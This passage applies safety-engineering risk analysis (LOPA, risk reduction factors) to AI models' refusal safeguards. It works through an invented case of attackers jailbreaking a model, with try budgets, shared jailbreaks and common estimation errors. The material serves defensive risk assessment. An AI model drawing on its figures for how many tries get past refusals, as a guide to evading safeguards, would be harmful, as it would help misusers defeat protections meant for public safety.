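SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires an RRF above 10, and the hypothetical safeguard's RRF is only 3.9. Whether the analyst may still count the safeguard depends on the method.

Conventional LOPA uses coarse steps. According to a US Department of Energy document, designers typically specify risk reduction factors in order-of-magnitude increments. Rounded down to such an increment, a factor of 3.9 becomes 1, which is no credit.

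Suppose the target in the invented case is one accident in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. Reducing the unguarded rate of 0.2 a year to that target requires an overall RRF of 20. If the analyst credits the refusal safeguard with an RRF of 3.9, the other layers have to supply a factor of 5.1. If the analyst gives it no credit, the other layers have to supply the full 20, perhaps through checks on people who order dangerous materials.

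It is safer to give no LOPA credit for an RRF below 10 and to use the measured value, with its range, in a fuller model that can represent dependence between layers. The RRF of 3.9 drops to 1.8 if attackers make ten times as many tries as the analyst guessed, and few analysts could rule that out. Two weak layers, each with an RRF of about 4 or 5, would also meet the target on paper only if they failed independently, and a group skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the other. There is still a reasonable case for counting the 3.9, because about 149 of the 200 attackers fail to get the help, and ignoring those failures makes the estimated risk almost four times too high.

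It may be right to cap a refusal safeguard's RRF at 10, even if the measured value is higher. In a podcast from Kenexis, a functional safety consultancy, Ed Marszal discusses when engineers may credit a plant's ordinary control system as a protection layer. The standard's Clause 9.3 limits that credit to a factor of 10. A refusal safeguard is in a similar position, because the network that refuses also does the product's everyday work. Marszal adds that a control system's hot standby, a duplicate ready to take over, is not redundancy. A filter built from a second copy of the same model could have the same weakness, if a prompt that misleads one copy also misleads the other.

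LOPA software often includes a checklist. By default, GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* requires an independent protection layer to be capable and available at least 90% of the time, specific to the hazard, independent of the initiating event, and verifiable by an industry standard. If two jailbreaks a year each stay open for 14 days, the invented safeguard is available 92.3% of the time. It meets the availability requirement but is not capable enough, because a fifth of the attackers succeed while it is working as intended. It is also hard to verify, because researchers still disagree about how to judge the model's answers and how to extrapolate results to more tries.

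### What a stated figure must include

Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, notes that analysts have to know the boundary of each layer to apply LOPA correctly. An RRF for refusals needs the same precision. "The safeguard has an RRF of 3.9" tells a reviewer almost nothing unless these five items come with it:

| Item | Entry in the invented case | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
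| Unit | One attacker's campaign, over all accounts | Per query, the same model has an RRF of 101 |
| Try budget | 10 tries for 70% of attackers, 100 for 25%, 1,000 for 5% | With ten times the tries, the RRF is 1.8 |
| Period | One year, with two shared jailbreaks open for 14 days each | In a month without a shared jailbreak, the RRF is 5.1 |
| Harm pathway | One answer to one request from the tested set, by people who could not get it elsewhere | A project that needs ten answers would have a different RRF |
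| Expiry | The next change to the model or its filters, a third shared jailbreak within a year, or six months | The figure would outlast the evidence for it |

The harm pathway should show what the safeguard includes. If the testers examined the trained refusal, a filter and account bans together, the analyst must not credit the bans again as a separate layer. The budget should also describe the attackers' tools and access. According to the Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, so that the estimates are conservative. Readers need to know this because it can make a safeguard look weaker than it is in use.

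An expiry condition suits the risk reduction factor for a refusal safeguard because, as the Forum notes, safeguards can become less effective when attackers develop new methods. When the condition occurs, the developer repeats the test or withdraws the figure. Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude 4 similarly lists continuing operating requirements for keeping them effective. Expiry conditions are uncommon in plant safety, where a scheduled test renews confidence in a valve.

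A safety case might state the result this way: "Over one year, this safeguard reduces the number of attackers who get one answer from the tested set by a factor of 3.9, assuming the stated budgets and two shared jailbreaks that each stay open for 14 days. This estimate expires when the model or its filters change, or after six months, whichever comes first." The safety case should also give an interval for the estimate, which would mostly reflect uncertainty about the attackers.

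### Common errors

The errors below do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. Each row applies one of them to the invented case.

| Error | Successful attackers a year, with the error | Correct number | Effect on the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying attackers by the tested PFD per query | 2 | 39 | 20 times too low |
| Multiplying attackers by the failure rate in the logs | 0.9 | 39 | 46 times too low |
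| Multiplying logged queries by the tested PFD per query | 90 | 39 | 2.3 times too high |
| Counting every harmful answer as a successful attacker | 162 | 39 | 4.2 times too high |
| Giving every attacker the average budget of 82 tries | 72 | 39 | 1.8 times too high |
| Giving every request the average success probability | 55 | 39 | 1.4 times too high |
| Leaving out shared jailbreaks | 39 | 51 | 1.3 times too low |
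| Treating a 60-day campaign as a single moment | 51 | 93 | 1.8 times too low |

The largest errors overstate the safeguard's effectiveness, and a reviewer can often spot them from the final number. For example, if a model refuses 99% of single queries and its developer claims an RRF near 100 against attackers, the claim is probably based on the PFD per query.

Averaging errors mostly overstate the risk, so they are less dangerous than errors that understate it, but they can hide a real improvement. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so a plausible total does not prove that the steps were correct.

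### Measuring time or cost instead

An analyst who doesn't trust any estimate of attackers' budgets can instead report how much effort it takes to get past the safeguard. In the invented example, an attacker who keeps trying gets an answer to 10% of requests within about 12 tries, to half within 185, and to 90% within about 12,500. At the bounty participants' pace of 114 queries an hour, that takes about six minutes, an hour and a half, and 110 hours.

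These figures depend on the model, the requests and the method of attack, but not on a guess about who will attack or how long they will persist. They also make it easy to compare two versions of a safeguard. But they do not give a yearly risk. To estimate that, the analyst has to combine them with a distribution of how much time attackers will spend, as in Clymer's model, which again requires guessing about attackers' behaviour.

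Another way to judge whether the effort matters is to compare it with the total effort the harmful project takes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who call a step of a cyberattack a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The same threshold works for a safeguard. If a harmful project takes 1,000 hours in total, a safeguard that accounts for an hour and a half of them is not a bottleneck, while one that accounts for 110 hours is.

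The paper prefers probabilities because a measure of effort has to combine time, money and knowledge in one unit, while a probability always has an explicit definition. It acknowledges that models based on effort may give a simpler notion of uplift. For refusals, effort is probably better for tracking progress between versions, and probability for combining the result with other layers in a risk calculation.

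### Step probabilities in SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, developed that method with a group of cybersecurity experts. It breaks yearly risk into four factors:

risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In one example, 10 actors each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each step in an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Experts or language models estimate a range for each factor, and a simulation draws thousands of combinations to show how uncertain the total is.

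*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of cyberattack and runs into the problem of units. The paper defines a campaign as one actor's effort to reach hundreds or thousands of targets, for instance by sending phishing emails, and an attack as an attempt on a single target. Some steps, such as researching a sector, happen once per campaign, while others happen for each target. When a model includes both kinds of steps, the paper sets the probability of the campaign-level steps to 100% and uses the single attack as the unit. If an actor does the campaign-level steps badly, the model lowers the probabilities of later steps, and if the actor fails at them completely, it lowers the number of attempts.

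They similarly ask experts for one probability that covers all of an attacker's moves through a network during an attack. They don't multiply the probabilities of the separate moves, because a method that worked once will probably work again. A PFD per campaign likewise uses one probability to cover all of a misuser's tries at a chatbot.

Their models have no refusal step. They assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. An analyst who adds a refusal safeguard should use it to reduce the number of actors who have AI help, not the chance that each attempt succeeds, because an actor who finds a working jailbreak can use it in all 200 attempts.

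If the risk without AI is $102 million and AI help raises the success rate per attempt from 6.4% to 9.6%, unrestricted access raises the total risk to $154 million. With a PFD of 0.257 per actor, about a quarter of the actors get the help, and the total is about $116 million. The safeguard therefore cuts the added risk by a factor of 3.9 but the total risk by a factor of only 1.3. Dividing the whole $154 million by 3.9 would give $39 million, far below the $102 million risk without AI.

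The method also has limits. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine risk models, and language models made the estimates for the other eight. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities, which suggests that attack frequency is the less reliable half of the calculation. The risk models do not link the number of actors to the chance of success, although a higher chance would probably attract more actors. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but argue that publishing them lets experts identify where they disagree. The same reasoning supports publishing the inputs to an RRF.

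### Whether anyone can predict the strength of a guardrail

The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) asks whether the popular idea of "guardrails" is too simple an account of how to control AI risks, and draws on safety engineering for more specific strategies. The comparison with engineering leads to an objection to any RRF for refusals. A road engineer can use the properties of a steel barrier's material and crash tests on the same design to predict how hard a vehicle can hit the barrier before it breaks. Nobody can yet predict from a model's training how many tries its refusals will withstand. The developer has to build the model and then attack it to find out, and the result may not hold for the next version.

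The objection is strong against forecasts. A developer has little basis for promising an RRF of 10 for a model still in training, or for assuming that next year's attackers will use nothing worse than last year's methods. The objection is weaker against a figure measured for a released model. Engineers also rely on observed failures for many devices, and few could derive a valve's PFD from its drawings. But a new model has only a short record, and its attackers are still learning.

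That is a reason to use wide intervals and short expiry dates. It is also a reason to use upper bounds rather than single estimates, such as the 1% bound that a large test with 300 failed attackers supports, because we can calculate such a bound without a theory of why the refusals held. Extending the bound to a method that nobody has tried would require the kind of prediction that is not yet possible.
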